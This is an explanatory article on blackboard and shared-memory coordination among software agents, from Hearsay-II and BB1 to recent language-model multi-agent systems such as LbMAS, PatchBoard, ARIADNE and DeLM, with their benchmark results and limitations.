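# Shared memory and blackboard coordination among cooperating AI agents

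## What is a blackboard, and how did the first one work?

A blackboard system is a computer program in which several specialist parts work on one problem by reading from and writing to a shared workspace. Each part posts its results there for any other part that can use them, so the parts don't need to communicate directly. According to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986), the first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976, and many systems with a similar organisation followed. Developers now use the same design to let several language models work together on research, software and errands for a user.

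These newer systems are made up of agents. An agent is a program that takes steps towards a goal, today usually a language model with tools such as web search or calendar access. The model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and schedule. The harness must put one agent's results into another's context window before the second agent can use them, so anyone who builds a system of several agents has to decide how the results get there.

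Cooperating agents can share information through direct messages or shared memory. With direct messages, one agent, the lead, often hands out subtasks to workers and combines what they report. Passing results from one agent to another is called a handoff. It usually takes the form of a summary, so the other agents don't see whatever the worker leaves out. Shared memory is any store that several agents can read and write, and each item in it is called an entry. A blackboard, or board for short, is a kind of shared memory where agents post partial results and read those of others while they solve a problem. A system can easily combine both methods, for example by having a lead hand out subtasks to workers that post to a board.

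### Boards, messages and a trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user has three agents. A calendar agent reads her diary, a booking agent searches for flights and hotels and can pay for them, and a budget agent tracks what she may spend. She asks for a trip to a conference in Lisbon on 12 and 13 November. The calendar agent posts on the blackboard that she is free from the evening of the 11th until noon on the 14th, and the budget agent posts a limit of 900 euros. The booking agent reads both entries and posts a return flight for 240 euros and three hotel nights at 130 euros each. The budget agent checks the total of 630 euros against the limit. The booking agent could also have posted a cheap flight first, and the calendar agent could have checked the dates afterwards. With direct messages, the booking agent would have to keep a list of which agents to tell about dates and which to tell about prices,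 and somebody would have to update that list whenever another agent joined.

A board reduces how many messages agents write, but not necessarily how much they read. If each of *n* agents writes to every other, one round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 12 for four agents and 90 for ten. With a board, the same round takes *n* writes. People often use these counts to show the advantage of a board, but they overstate it, because an entry has no effect until some agent reads it. If each of ten agents reads the nine entries the others have posted, the round still involves 90 readings, and every entry a language model reads takes up room in its context window. Agents that reread the whole board each round read even more. Over five rounds, ten such agents read 1,500 entries in total, while direct messages would deliver 450.

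So the saving depends on how selectively the agents read. Corkill's 1991 overview, *Blackboard Systems*, describes the same problem in the classical systems. As contributions accumulate, a specialist should not have to scan the entire board to check whether a particular item is there. Corkill's two remedies are to divide the board into regions by kind of information, and to have each specialist register in advance the kinds of change that concern it, so that the system alerts it when one occurs. In the trip example, the budget agent would register for prices and would not read entries about departure gates.

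A blackboard also keeps its entries. Corkill pointed out that a contribution may seem irrelevant when it arrives but matter much later, once work on other parts of the problem has given it context. A message that reached the wrong agent, or the right agent too early, can't be used later unless the recipient happens to have kept it.

Shared memories also differ in how long they should keep entries. The Lisbon board is a workspace for one problem, and the user loses nothing if the harness wipes it once she is home. A note that she prefers aisle seats, or that her passport expires in March, belongs in a store that may last for years and that other agents will consult on other trips. A wrong entry on the board spoils one trip at most, but one in the lasting store can spoil every trip until someone finds it.

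### The classical model

Corkill explained the classical design with a metaphor. Human specialists sit beside a large blackboard with a problem written on it. Each watches the board until there is enough on it for her to add something, and her addition may allow another specialist to contribute. Nii used almost the same metaphor, which *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems* quotes: "a collection of intelligent agents who are gathered around a blackboard".

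A working blackboard system has three components: the knowledge sources, the board and the controller. The knowledge sources are specialist modules. Each can act when the board contains something it can use, and none needs to know that the others exist. The board holds the input data, the partial solutions and the final one. The controller picks which knowledge source acts next when several could. Corkill considered the controller essential. His extreme example of a system wrongly presented as a blackboard system was a set of FORTRAN routines that communicate through a block of common variables, because it lacks both the close interaction of specialists and the separate control. The term is now used more loosely, and builders of language-model agents will call a shared file a blackboard.

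Corkill's controller must choose between knowledge sources without having their expertise. If it had that expertise, nobody could add or replace a knowledge source without rewriting the controller. In his solution, each knowledge source that is ready to act first gives a quick estimate of what it would contribute, how good the contribution would be and what resources it would need. The controller compares the estimates and runs only the one it selects.

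### Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II grew out of Hearsay-I, which had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words and a very limited grammar, according to Erman and Lesser in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*. Hearsay-I followed one interpretation at a time and backtracked when that one failed. To handle a larger vocabulary, the Carnegie Mellon team wanted to keep many rival interpretations available at once, and they used the blackboard to store them.

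*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) gives the fullest account of the program and its tests. It traces the difficulty of understanding speech to two kinds of error. First, speakers vary, hesitate and talk over background noise, so the sound departs from the ideal message. Second, any theory the listener applies to the sound is incomplete. Uncertainty at one level multiplies at the next. A listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four candidate phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". Without a grammar, Hearsay-II's vocabulary of 1,011 words would allow about 10^18 six-word strings.

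The task was to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. The board had levels, from raw sound at the bottom to a database query at the top, and each knowledge source read from one or more levels and wrote to another.

| Level | What an entry at this level is | Knowledge source that writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | measurements of the sound wave | SEG |
| Segment | a short stretch of sound with likely speech sounds | SEG |
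| Syllable | a class of similar syllables | POM |
| Word | a word such as "Feldman" | MOW, later VERIFY |
| Word sequence | neighbouring words that may belong together | WORD-SEQ |
| Phrase | a sequence that the full grammar allows | PARSE, CONCAT |
| Database interface | a query in unambiguous form | SEMANT |

Each entry on the blackboard was a hypothesis with a label (such as the word "flying"), a start and end time within the utterance, a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and links to the hypotheses that supported it. Two hypotheses that explained the same stretch of sound in incompatible ways could both stay on the blackboard until the system had more evidence to choose between them.

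Each knowledge source consisted of a condition and an action. MOW, the module that proposed words, ran when a new syllable hypothesis appeared, and its action was to look up words containing that syllable and post them. POM, which posted the syllables, contained no reference to MOW. It wrote to the board, and that change triggered MOW. Another module, RPOL, updated the ratings after every change at any level.

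Hearsay-II's controller, the scheduler, ran in a cycle. It computed a priority for every action in its queue and ran the one with the highest. A monitor program registered what that action had changed on the board and queued the condition programs of any knowledge sources registered for such changes. If a program's condition was met, it added an action to the queue. Each action came with a description of the hypotheses that had triggered it and the sort of entry it would probably write. To set the action's priority, the scheduler weighed these against the best hypotheses so far for each level and each part of the utterance. If a leading hypothesis went for some time without growing into a larger one, the scheduler lowered the confidence assigned to it.

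### From sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues followed one 2.25-second utterance through the program in 39 steps. The speaker wanted to narrow an earlier list of articles to those by two authors and asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

The program first worked upwards from the signal in a fixed order. SEG cut the signal into segments and scored each against 98 labels for speech sounds. POM grouped the segments into classes of syllables. MOW then posted 90 candidate words, about 1.5 per cent of the vocabulary for each word spoken. These included four of the six spoken words ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), and the other 86 were wrong. The program had not yet found "any" or "Feigenbaum".

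The ratings of single words were too unreliable to build on, so WORD-SEQ looked for words that were adjacent in time and that the grammar allowed side by side. It posted four islands from which the search could spread, two of them correct: "are" at the start (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

From here on, the program moved back and forth between parts of the sentence. The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are". VERIFY compared them with the sound and rejected 277. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" scored highest, at 85, while the correct word, "any", scored only 65. A program that moved strictly from left to right and always took the best-rated word would have continued with "Are Reddy". The scheduler instead turned to the end of the sentence. Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 76 failed the comparison with the sound,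 and "Feigenbaum" scored highest of the rest, at 80. This was lower than Reddy's score, but the scheduler also gave weight to length, because a long name that fits the sound is stronger evidence than a short one.

The program then worked backwards from "Feigenbaum and Feldman". It tried "by", "about", "cite" and "not" in front of the phrase, and the resulting phrases scored almost the same, at 84, 83, 83 and 83. The next word back separated them. Before "about Feigenbaum" the grammar allowed only "what", which matched the sound with a score of 10. Before "by Feigenbaum" it allowed ten words, and one of them, "any", was already on the board with a score of 65, because the search from the left had put it there twelve steps earlier. When CONCAT joined "any" to the phrase, it also found that "any" was the last word of another hypothesis, "are any", and merged the two. The whole sentence was now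 on the board with a rating of 85.

The search continued after the program found a complete sentence, since a better one might still turn up. STOP removed several dozen hypotheses that had no prospect of beating the sentence already found. The program spent eleven more steps on rivals such as "Are Reddy cited by" before it ran out of promising moves and accepted the sentence. In step 39, SEMANT turned it into a query. Mergers of this kind occurred in about half the runs with this grammar, and about 80 per cent of them produced correct phrases.

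### How well it worked

At the end of 1976 the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 sentences that were new to it. It produced a wrong query for 9 per cent of them and failed to recognise 19 per cent word for word. DARPA, the United States defence research agency that paid for the work, had asked in 1971 for less than 10 per cent error in meaning with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, so the system nominally met the main target. But 9 per cent was only two sentences, and a third wrong query would have raised the rate to 13 per cent. DARPA had also asked for many speakers, whereas all the test sentences came from one speaker, and the team had first tuned the system to his voice with 20 to 30 training sentences.

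We can learn more about the design from the comparisons the team made within its own system. In one experiment, they turned off the scheduler's selection and ran every ready action in every round. Word-for-word errors rose from 29 to 48 per cent, and processing took more than twice as long. In another, spreading from islands produced 33 per cent errors, compared with 53 per cent for a left-to-right search. These experiments used different versions of the system, so their figures can't be compared directly with those from the final test, but both support the design.

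They also found that this freedom did harm at the lower levels. In earlier versions, the scheduler chose steps at every level by following the most promising entries, but the early ratings were unreliable. MOW posted only about three quarters of the words actually spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth, with about twenty wrong words competing for the same stretch of sound. The team therefore fixed the order of the steps up to the word level and let the scheduler choose only above it.

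This suggests that the design suits problems where the clearest evidence could be anywhere in the input. In speech, nobody can say beforehand which part of a sentence will come through clearly. In the Feigenbaum question it was the beginning and the end, but in the next question it might be the middle. A program with a fixed order of steps has to work through the unclear parts to reach the clear ones, while a blackboard system can start wherever the evidence is good and use what it finds to narrow the choices elsewhere. Erman and colleagues called this opportunistic problem solving. Corkill's list of suitable cases also includes systems with many developers and systems that combine very different existing programs. In these cases, independent knowledge sources let each team build and test its own part.

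Some in the DARPA programme doubted that indirect communication was best. In HWIM, Bolt Beranek and Newman's system, the modules called one another directly, through data formats made for each pair. This made new modules harder to add, but it meant the designers knew enough about the modules to devise a search strategy that guaranteed the first complete sentence it found was the best the system could find. Hearsay-II could not guarantee this. The team at the Stanford Research Institute favoured direct calls for a different reason. Modules could guide each other, and much of that guidance would go unused if everything had to pass through a common store.

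Other groups soon applied the framework to images, protein crystals and sonar-like signals. Lesser and Erman divided Hearsay-II among several processors, each with only part of the information. That line of work later led to partial global planning, a method by which agents make a joint plan. Psychologists also borrowed from the framework, most visibly in global workspace theory, an account of consciousness.

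### BB1: a board for the controller

Hearsay-II kept most of its knowledge about what to do next in the scheduler's formula. The team set the formula's parameters by watching training runs and kept them fixed during tests. Two knowledge sources could adjust the search while it ran by raising or lowering the number of words and sequences that others should post. Erman and colleagues valued keeping these adjustments separate from the posting itself, because a small change to one of the two sources could make the whole search run left to right. But the strategy as a whole was not on the blackboard, and no knowledge source could examine or revise it.

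Frederick Hayes-Roth, a member of the Hearsay-II team, and Barbara Hayes-Roth took a first step beyond this in a model of how people plan a day of errands. Its board had five planes, including an executive plane for decisions about where to direct effort. In the mid-1980s Barbara Hayes-Roth built the idea into a general system, BB1, which put control decisions on their own board and added control knowledge sources to read and write it. These could post a strategy, check whether the work was going as expected, and replace the strategy if the work stalled or time ran short.

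For the trip to Lisbon, the control board might hold the entry "settle the dates before looking at hotels". If hotels near the conference began to sell out, a control knowledge source could replace it with "reserve a refundable room now", and the controller would rank the waiting actions differently from then on. In a system like Hearsay-II, a programmer would have had to foresee that case when setting the parameters.

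BB1 made it possible to mix styles of control. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Hayes-Roth, 1987) combined top-down planning, opportunistic focus on whatever looks best at the moment, and reasoning backwards from a goal, and demonstrated all three in PROTEAN, a program that worked out the structure of proteins. The drawback is that the system uses computing time to decide what to do next as well as to solve the user's problem. GBB, another general system from the same years, was designed for fast retrieval from the board instead.

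### What the systems cost

The design of a blackboard system required a lot of computation. Before every step the scheduler had to compare all the waiting actions, and every result had to pass through the board in a uniform format. Erman and colleagues found that this format helped knowledge sources work together but hindered the work inside each one. Most modules kept their intermediate results in private data structures, and when the team tried to move this internal work onto the board, it either failed or slowed the system intolerably.

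The clearest evidence of how much computation the blackboard required comes from HARPY, a rival system from the same university, which the team tested on the same task. HARPY had no blackboard or scheduler. Its builders compiled vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation in advance into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computing time, and the program then searched this network for the path that best matched the sound. In the official comparison of September 1976, HARPY misunderstood 5 per cent of its sentences and Hearsay-II misunderstood 9 per cent. HARPY needed 28 million machine instructions for each second of speech, while Hearsay-II needed 85 million. HARPY was the only system in the programme that clearly met DARPA's goals.

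Part of the gap had little to do with the board. HARPY had better rules for how words run together, and its builders had tuned it far longer. But Erman and colleagues also credited HARPY's design, because its search took so little computation that it could keep weak candidates for longer and so discarded the right one less often. They concluded that once people understand a problem well enough to write down a satisfactory method for it, they can compile that method and run it directly, and the flexibility of a system like Hearsay-II no longer justifies its overhead. They expected HARPY's approach to run into trouble on tasks that need kinds of knowledge that do not fit into one network.

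Building the system took about three years. On average, two programmers maintained the framework, which was some 300 pages of code, while about eight researchers wrote the knowledge sources. There were around 40 of these, and each took one or two people between two months and three years. The first complete configuration ran in January 1976 and got more than 90 per cent of sentences wrong, with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had replaced it with a substantially different set of knowledge sources, which produced the results above. They took this speed as a sign that the framework had been worth building, and believed that building each version from scratch would have taken more work overall. Nobody tested that belief, though so large an improvement in eight months is impressive.

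Later builders could start from a framework. Nii (1986), in *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, distinguished application systems, where the machinery is bound up with knowledge of one domain, from skeletal systems, which supply the machinery and let others add the knowledge. BB1 and GBB are skeletal systems. Even so, few blackboard systems had reached everyday use by 1991. Corkill reported that Lee Erman, of the Hearsay-II team, had conjectured in 1989 that the advantages of a blackboard do not scale down to simple problems, and that developers who use one to explore a hard problem may learn enough to rebuild the program without it. Corkill accepted that such rebuilding had happened in some cases, but he put more of the blame on shortages of ready-made software and experienced developers, and expected both to pass. He worked at Blackboard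 Technology Group, which had a commercial interest in that answer, and HARPY's results fit Erman's explanation better.

### Linda

In the mid-1980s, David Gelernter at Yale proposed a similar idea for parallel programming called Linda, a small set of operations that a programmer adds to an ordinary language such as C. Concurrent processes share a tuple space, a store of short ordered records such as ("flight", "Lisbon", 240). The operation *out* puts a record into the space. The operation *rd* copies a record that matches a pattern, such as a flight to Lisbon at any price, and *in* does the same but also removes the record. If nothing matches, the process waits until something does. As on a blackboard, the process that writes a record doesn't have to specify which process will read it, and may have finished running before any process does. Because *in* removes records, Linda is useful for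 dividing up work. If two processes try to take the same task record, only one gets it. A tuple space has no levels, ratings or scheduler, so a process that finds three matching records receives any one of them, not necessarily the best.

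## How does a controller decide which agent writes next?

Hearsay-II's scheduler relied on levels and credibility ratings, but many boards for language-model agents have neither because their entries are free text. Some builders therefore have another language model read the board and choose which agents act next. Others post a request and let agents volunteer, or write rules that ordinary code can apply.

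*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review comparing classical and current designs, counts a shared store as a blackboard only if the agents' contributions change a common representation of the problem and the choice of the next agent depends on that representation. A shared file of notes doesn't meet this standard if the agents take turns in a fixed order, because the notes don't affect whose turn it is.

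### A language model as controller

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents LbMAS as the first blackboard system made of language-model agents. LbMAS answers exam-style questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Its agents have no tools and only write text.

For each question *q*, a model first proposes one to three experts who might help. A question about a chemical reaction might call for an organic chemist and a spectroscopist. In symbols,

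{(E₁, D₁), …, (Eₙ, Dₙ)} = AG(q, I),

where AG is the model that generates the agents, I is its instruction, E is an expert's identity and D is a short description of what that expert knows. The harness turns each pair into an agent by writing it into a prompt. It picks the underlying model at random from two, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion.

Five agents with fixed roles join the experts on every question. The planner breaks a hard question into parts. The critic points out errors on the board, and the cleaner deletes entries it considers useless or redundant. The conflict-resolver looks for entries that disagree and names the agents that wrote them. Those agents can then debate in a private space, after which each posts a revised entry on the public board. The decider judges whether the board holds enough for a final answer and, if so, gives it.

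At the start of each round the controller, which is also a language model, reads the question, everything on the board B and the descriptions of the agents. It returns a list of names:

chosen agents = ConU(q, B, {D₁, …, Dₙ}).

The chosen agents act one after another. Agent Aᵢ receives the whole board, B, in its prompt and produces an entry, mᵢ = Exec(Aᵢ, B). The harness updates the board to B ∪ {mᵢ} before it calls the next agent, so later agents can respond to entries from the same round. A fixed-role agent with nothing to add can reply that it is waiting for more information. Agents have no memory of their own, so an agent can access even its own earlier reasoning only through the board.

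The rounds stop when the decider gives an answer, or after four. If the decider still hasn't answered, every agent proposes an answer, and the harness adds up how similar each one is to all the others:

V(aᵢ) = Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over every other answer aⱼ.

The answer with the highest V wins. For example, five agents might answer 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, with each matching pair counting as 1 and each differing pair as 0. Each 12 scores 2 because it matches two other answers, and 15 and 9 score 0, so the majority answer wins even if it is wrong.

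### What LbMAS gained

Han and Zhang compared LbMAS with single models that reason step by step and with other multi-agent systems. The best of these on average was ChatEval, in which agents debate before they answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show results for boards whose agents all ran on the same model.

| Benchmark | LbMAS | ChatEval | One Qwen | One Llama | All-Qwen board | All-Llama board |
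|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.35 | 84.21 | 84.82 | 81.31 | 84.12 | 81.22 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.43 | 93.25 | 92.74 | 92.74 | 94.11 | 91.72 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 54.04 | 51.26 | 44.94 | 35.35 | 47.47 | 50.50 |
| BBH (reasoning about dates) | 90.00 | 90.00 | 87.20 | 81.20 | 87.60 | 90.00 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.80 | 70.20 | 76.40 | 62.20 | 78.60 | 58.40 |
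| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.46 | 94.46 | 94.46 | 94.84 | 96.05 | 92.57 |
| Average | 81.68 | 80.56 | 80.09 | 74.60 | 81.33 | 77.40 |

LbMAS had the highest average, but it led ChatEval by only 1.1 points and a single Qwen model by 1.6. Nearly all of its lead over Qwen comes from the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. On the other five benchmarks, the averages for LbMAS and Qwen differ by less than 0.1 points. The GPQA result also depended on the limit of four rounds. With a limit of two, six or eight, LbMAS scored between 51.0 and 53.0, much closer to ChatEval's score.

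On MATH, LbMAS scored 72.8, below the 76.4 of one Qwen model working alone. Han and Zhang attributed this to Llama, which is weaker at mathematics. The all-Qwen board's score of 78.6 supports that explanation, so assigning models at random lowered LbMAS's score by almost six points on this benchmark. The all-Llama board scored below a single Llama on four of the six benchmarks, most clearly in mathematics, though it did far better on GPQA and on dates. The losses may have occurred because a critic that often makes arithmetic mistakes is a poor judge of other agents' arithmetic. Both models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best available, so these margins are weak evidence of what a board would add to a current model.

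LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the 500 MATH problems, or about 9,400 per problem. ChatEval used 5.5 million. AFlow and MaAS, which first search for a good arrangement of agents on training examples, used 16.7 million and 13.0 million and scored slightly lower than LbMAS. MultiPersona, another debate system, used only 2.2 million but scored 65.8. Han and Zhang gave no token count for the single models, which would normally need far fewer. Prompts made up more than three quarters of LbMAS's tokens, as expected when every chosen agent reads the whole board.

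Removing the controller from LbMAS and letting every agent decide for itself in each round whether to respond hardly changed the scores. MMLU and MATH rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the system answered one fewer GPQA question correctly. Token use, however, was 2.9 to 4.5 times as high. The controller in LbMAS therefore mainly reduces token use. Other systems, such as DeLM, have no controller by design.

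### Agents that volunteer

LbMAS's controller chooses agents by their descriptions, so the descriptions need to be accurate. Accurate descriptions are hard to write when each agent holds hundreds of files that nobody has catalogued. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) built a blackboard system for this situation in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. Given a question and a large collection of data files, the system has to write a program that loads the right files and computes the answer.

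Before any question arrives, a language model sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets its own file agent, which opens some of the files and notes how they are laid out and what cleaning they need. Another agent searches the web. When a question comes in, a central agent takes at most ten actions to answer it. With each action, it can plan, reason, run code, post a request on the board, or give its final program.

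Every helper reads the central agent's request, which is addressed to no one in particular, and decides whether it has something to contribute. In the Lisbon example, the central agent would ask which evenings the user is free around 12 November, and the calendar agent would answer, even though nobody had listed it as the agent that holds the diary. In one of Salemi and colleagues' own examples, three of eight helpers responded and together supplied all the files the question needed.

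Salemi and colleagues have the helpers write their replies on a separate board that only the central agent can read, so that the helpers don't influence each other. The modules of Hearsay-II built on each other's findings, but these helpers can do so only if the central agent passes a finding on in a new request. The system therefore only partly meets the review's standard for a blackboard.

The tests used 448 questions from KramaBench, DSBench and DA-Code. KramaBench already required a search for files, and the team adapted the other two by pooling each benchmark's files into one collection. The most informative comparison is with a lead that had the same helpers but had to call them by name. Of two simpler systems, one put all the files into one prompt and the other retrieved the five files that best matched the question. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks, in per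 cent.

| Model | All files in one prompt | Five retrieved files | Lead calls workers by name | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.03 | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.32 | 14.52 | 14.49 | 16.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.71 | 18.51 | 24.01 | 28.53 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.11 | 23.00 | 27.63 | 31.43 |

The blackboard scored highest with all four models, which is good evidence that its advantage is real, though the advantage is between two and five points. Salemi and colleagues reported relative gains of 13 to 57 per cent over the best alternative. The 57 per cent gain is Qwen3-Coder's rise from 5.03 to 7.90, and even with the blackboard that model failed more than nine times in ten.

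In one example, a question about cancer patients required their ages from one spreadsheet and a particular protein score, APP-Z, from another. The board version found both and computed the correct answer, 60. The version with a lead chose a spreadsheet with a more general measure of protein abundance and got 74. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the board was also better at finding files overall, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.51 for the lead. F1 combines the share of needed files found with the share of chosen files that were right. But the lead found the right files more reliably on the legal and wildfire questions.

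The evidence that the board's advantage grows with the number of files is weaker. Salemi and colleagues cite the astronomy questions, which have by far the largest collection, at 1,556 files, and report a relative improvement of 211 per cent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8.47 to 17.95 with the board, which is an improvement of 112 per cent. Because there are only 12 astronomy questions, that rise amounts to about one more correct answer.

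On a sample of 50 questions, the board, where helpers volunteer, also cost 1.8 times as much per question as the lead that called workers by name. It took about the same time because the helpers worked in parallel. The comparison did not give both systems the same budget, so some of the board's advantage could come from the extra tokens alone. Volunteers also don't give quick estimates of the kind Corkill described, so each one does the work in full before the central agent decides what to use.

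*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a way to choose among volunteers before they act. Three agents trained for web research (one searches, one opens pages and one finds text within them) see the same conversation and make sealed bids for each turn, but only one acts. A bid is the share of its income for the turn that an agent promises to pass to the agent that acted before it, in return for the state that agent left behind. An agent that overrates its usefulness can still win the turn, but it keeps less of what it earns.

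### Fixed rules and checked edits

LbMAS and the board for data files both accept whatever text an agent writes. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restricts what agents can write. A model called the Architect runs once, at the start of the task, and draws up a blueprint. The blueprint defines the board's fields, which agents will take part, which fields each may read and change, how much of the board each may see, and which changes should trigger which agent. From then on, an ordinary program called the kernel controls the board, and language models influence who acts next only through the edits they make.

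Suppose the Lisbon trip ran on PatchBoard. The blueprint might let the booking agent add flights but not alter the spending limit, and might include a rule that a new price wakes the budget agent. The booking agent would then receive a limited view of the board and propose an edit, such as adding a flight for 240 euros. The kernel applies each edit to a temporary copy of the board and accepts it only if it passes five tests:

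Accept = Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, W) ∧ (Ŝ ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid(Ŝ) ∧ Inv(S, Δ, Ŝ).

Here Δ is the edit, W lists the fields the agent may change, S is the current board and Ŝ is the trial copy after the edit. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊥ stands for an edit that could not be applied. The edit must have the right form, the agent must have permission to make it, it must apply without error, the new board must fit the schema (the definition of its fields), and the change must not break any other rule in the blueprint. If any test fails, the kernel logs the edit with the reason and leaves the board unchanged. If all five pass, it updates the board and checks whether the change triggers a rule that wakes another agent.

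Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent completes chores by typing commands. In one game, the acting agent had to put a clean apple on the dining table. After washing the apple, it tried to put the apple down before walking to the table. A verifying agent marked the action as impossible and posted a hint, and the acting agent then walked over and finished the chore. The failed attempt stayed in the log but never became part of the board that later agents read.

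PatchBoard completed 533 of 630 games (84.6 per cent) within 20 steps. Flock, a blackboard framework, completed 388, and a LangGraph system in which a supervisor directs three subordinate agents completed 194. All three used the same model, Qwen-plus. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per completed game, Flock 64,200 and the LangGraph system 368,300. PatchBoard and Flock used almost the same number of tokens per game attempted, about 39,000, so PatchBoard's lower figure per completed game comes almost entirely from completing more games.

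These margins are much larger than LbMAS's, but the comparison has weaknesses. The 630 games were 126 different games, each played five times at a setting that makes the model's output nearly repeatable, so they provide less evidence than 630 different games would. Zhang and colleagues also set up the rival systems themselves. Flock ran with only a planner and an executor, whereas PatchBoard had an agent to check its actions in the apple game. Their tests within one design give stronger evidence. Two boards without PatchBoard's checks, one plain and one with structured fields, completed fewer games than the full system. Removing the limit on what each agent sees also clearly lowered success, and the tightest limit tested, 1,000 characters, worked best. LbMAS, by contrast, shows every chosen agent the whole board.

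They then inserted several kinds of fault, 200 of each. PatchBoard let through no malformed or unauthorised edits, while the structured board without checks accepted 52 per cent of the unauthorised ones. PatchBoard did accept 43 per cent of the false statements, because a false price can have the right form, but the structured board accepted 66 per cent.

### Search as a controller

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a search algorithm to control a board for programming contests. The board's four parts hold the problem's constraints, the possible strategies, the tests and failures so far, and the repairs. The controller keeps a tree of program drafts and picks which to develop next at random, with better odds for drafts with higher scores. The score for draft u is UCB(u) = X̄(u) + C√(ln(N(v) + 1)/N(u)), where X̄(u) is the average reward the draft has earned, N(u) and N(v) count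 the visits to it and to its parent, and C sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried drafts. Across four models and four benchmarks, ARIADNE solved 29.7 per cent of problems with its first submitted program, compared with 17.7 per cent for the best rival, CodeSim.

Wei and colleagues also changed only the controller and kept the board and agents. With GPT-4o, the tree search averaged 34.0 per cent over the four benchmarks, and a controller that always took the step that looked best at the time averaged 26.4. CodeSim with the same model averaged 17.6. The choice of controller made a large difference, whereas removing LbMAS's controller barely affected its accuracy. A controller may help more in programming contests because tests show which drafts are improving, while LbMAS's controller must rely on the agents' opinions.

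### When the controller fails

| | LbMAS | Board for data files | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next actor | A model that reads the whole board each round | Each helper, after the central agent posts a request | Code that applies rules set at the start |
| What agents may write | Free text; the cleaner may have entries deleted | Requests from the central agent; replies that only it can read | Edits to the fields their role may change |
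| How control can go wrong | The model leaves out an agent it needs | The central agent asks for the wrong thing | The blueprint lacks a rule or a field |

In LbMAS, calling too many agents seems to do little harm beyond raising the cost, because accuracy held up when every agent could respond in every round. Calling too few could be worse. If the controller leaves out the one expert that would have noticed an error, it has at most three more rounds to correct the omission. Han and Zhang did not test a controller that chooses badly. Even if the controller never calls the decider, the vote still produces an answer.

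The board for data files avoids sending a task to the wrong worker, but it depends heavily on the central agent. A badly worded request from that agent can bring detailed replies about the wrong files, and Salemi and colleagues prompt it to trust the replies. Only the central agent sees all the replies and writes the final program, so no helper can notice the error.

PatchBoard's kernel applies its rules consistently and can detect when agents are stuck in a loop. It stopped 96 per cent of the loops that Zhang and colleagues introduced, compared with 39 per cent for the structured board without checks. But the kernel depends on a blueprint that the Architect, a language model, writes before work begins and does not revise. The kernel can check the blueprint's form, but not whether its rules suit the task. If the Architect omitted the rule that a new price wakes the budget agent, the booking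 agent could add one expensive hotel after another, and every edit would pass all five tests.

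## Can agents coordinate through a board without a controller?

Language-model agents can run at the same time, so they do not need a controller to give them turns. They still have to divide the work, and they lose time whenever one waits for another or repeats its work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeLM, a system from Stanford University in which the agents coordinate themselves through a board and a list of tasks.

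DeLM targets long programming jobs. It runs on top of Codex or Claude Code, the coding harnesses of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both already let a lead agent hand subtasks to subagents, but this can leave the lead idle. On one task, which involved building the processor, graphics and sound of a games console, Claude Code's lead spent 73 per cent of its time waiting for its subagents. On the same task, four DeLM agents spent 2 per cent of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster, though the average gains were much smaller.

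### The shared context and the task queue

Each DeLM agent works on its own copy of the project and submits a complete solution. The agents communicate only through a task queue and a board, which Mao and colleagues call the shared context.

The shared context holds three kinds of entry. A FACT records a finding, a FAIL records an approach or hypothesis that turned out to be wrong, and a completion summary gives the result of a finished subtask. Each FACT or FAIL states where it applies and the evidence for it. Agents are told to keep the main text to about 400 characters and the evidence to about 200.

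Program files are too long for such entries, so an agent's entry points to a snapshot of the files that DeLM stores separately. Another agent can use the command *expand* to inspect the changes or *apply* to copy the files into its own workspace. DeLM blocks the copy if it would overwrite local changes that DeLM can't account for.

An agent's first read returns the whole board. After that, each read returns only new entries and changes in task status, though the agent can ask for older entries. This avoids most of the repeated reading that makes a simple board inefficient. Agents are instructed to read the board at the start, before taking up a new subproblem, before assembling their final solution and before submitting it.

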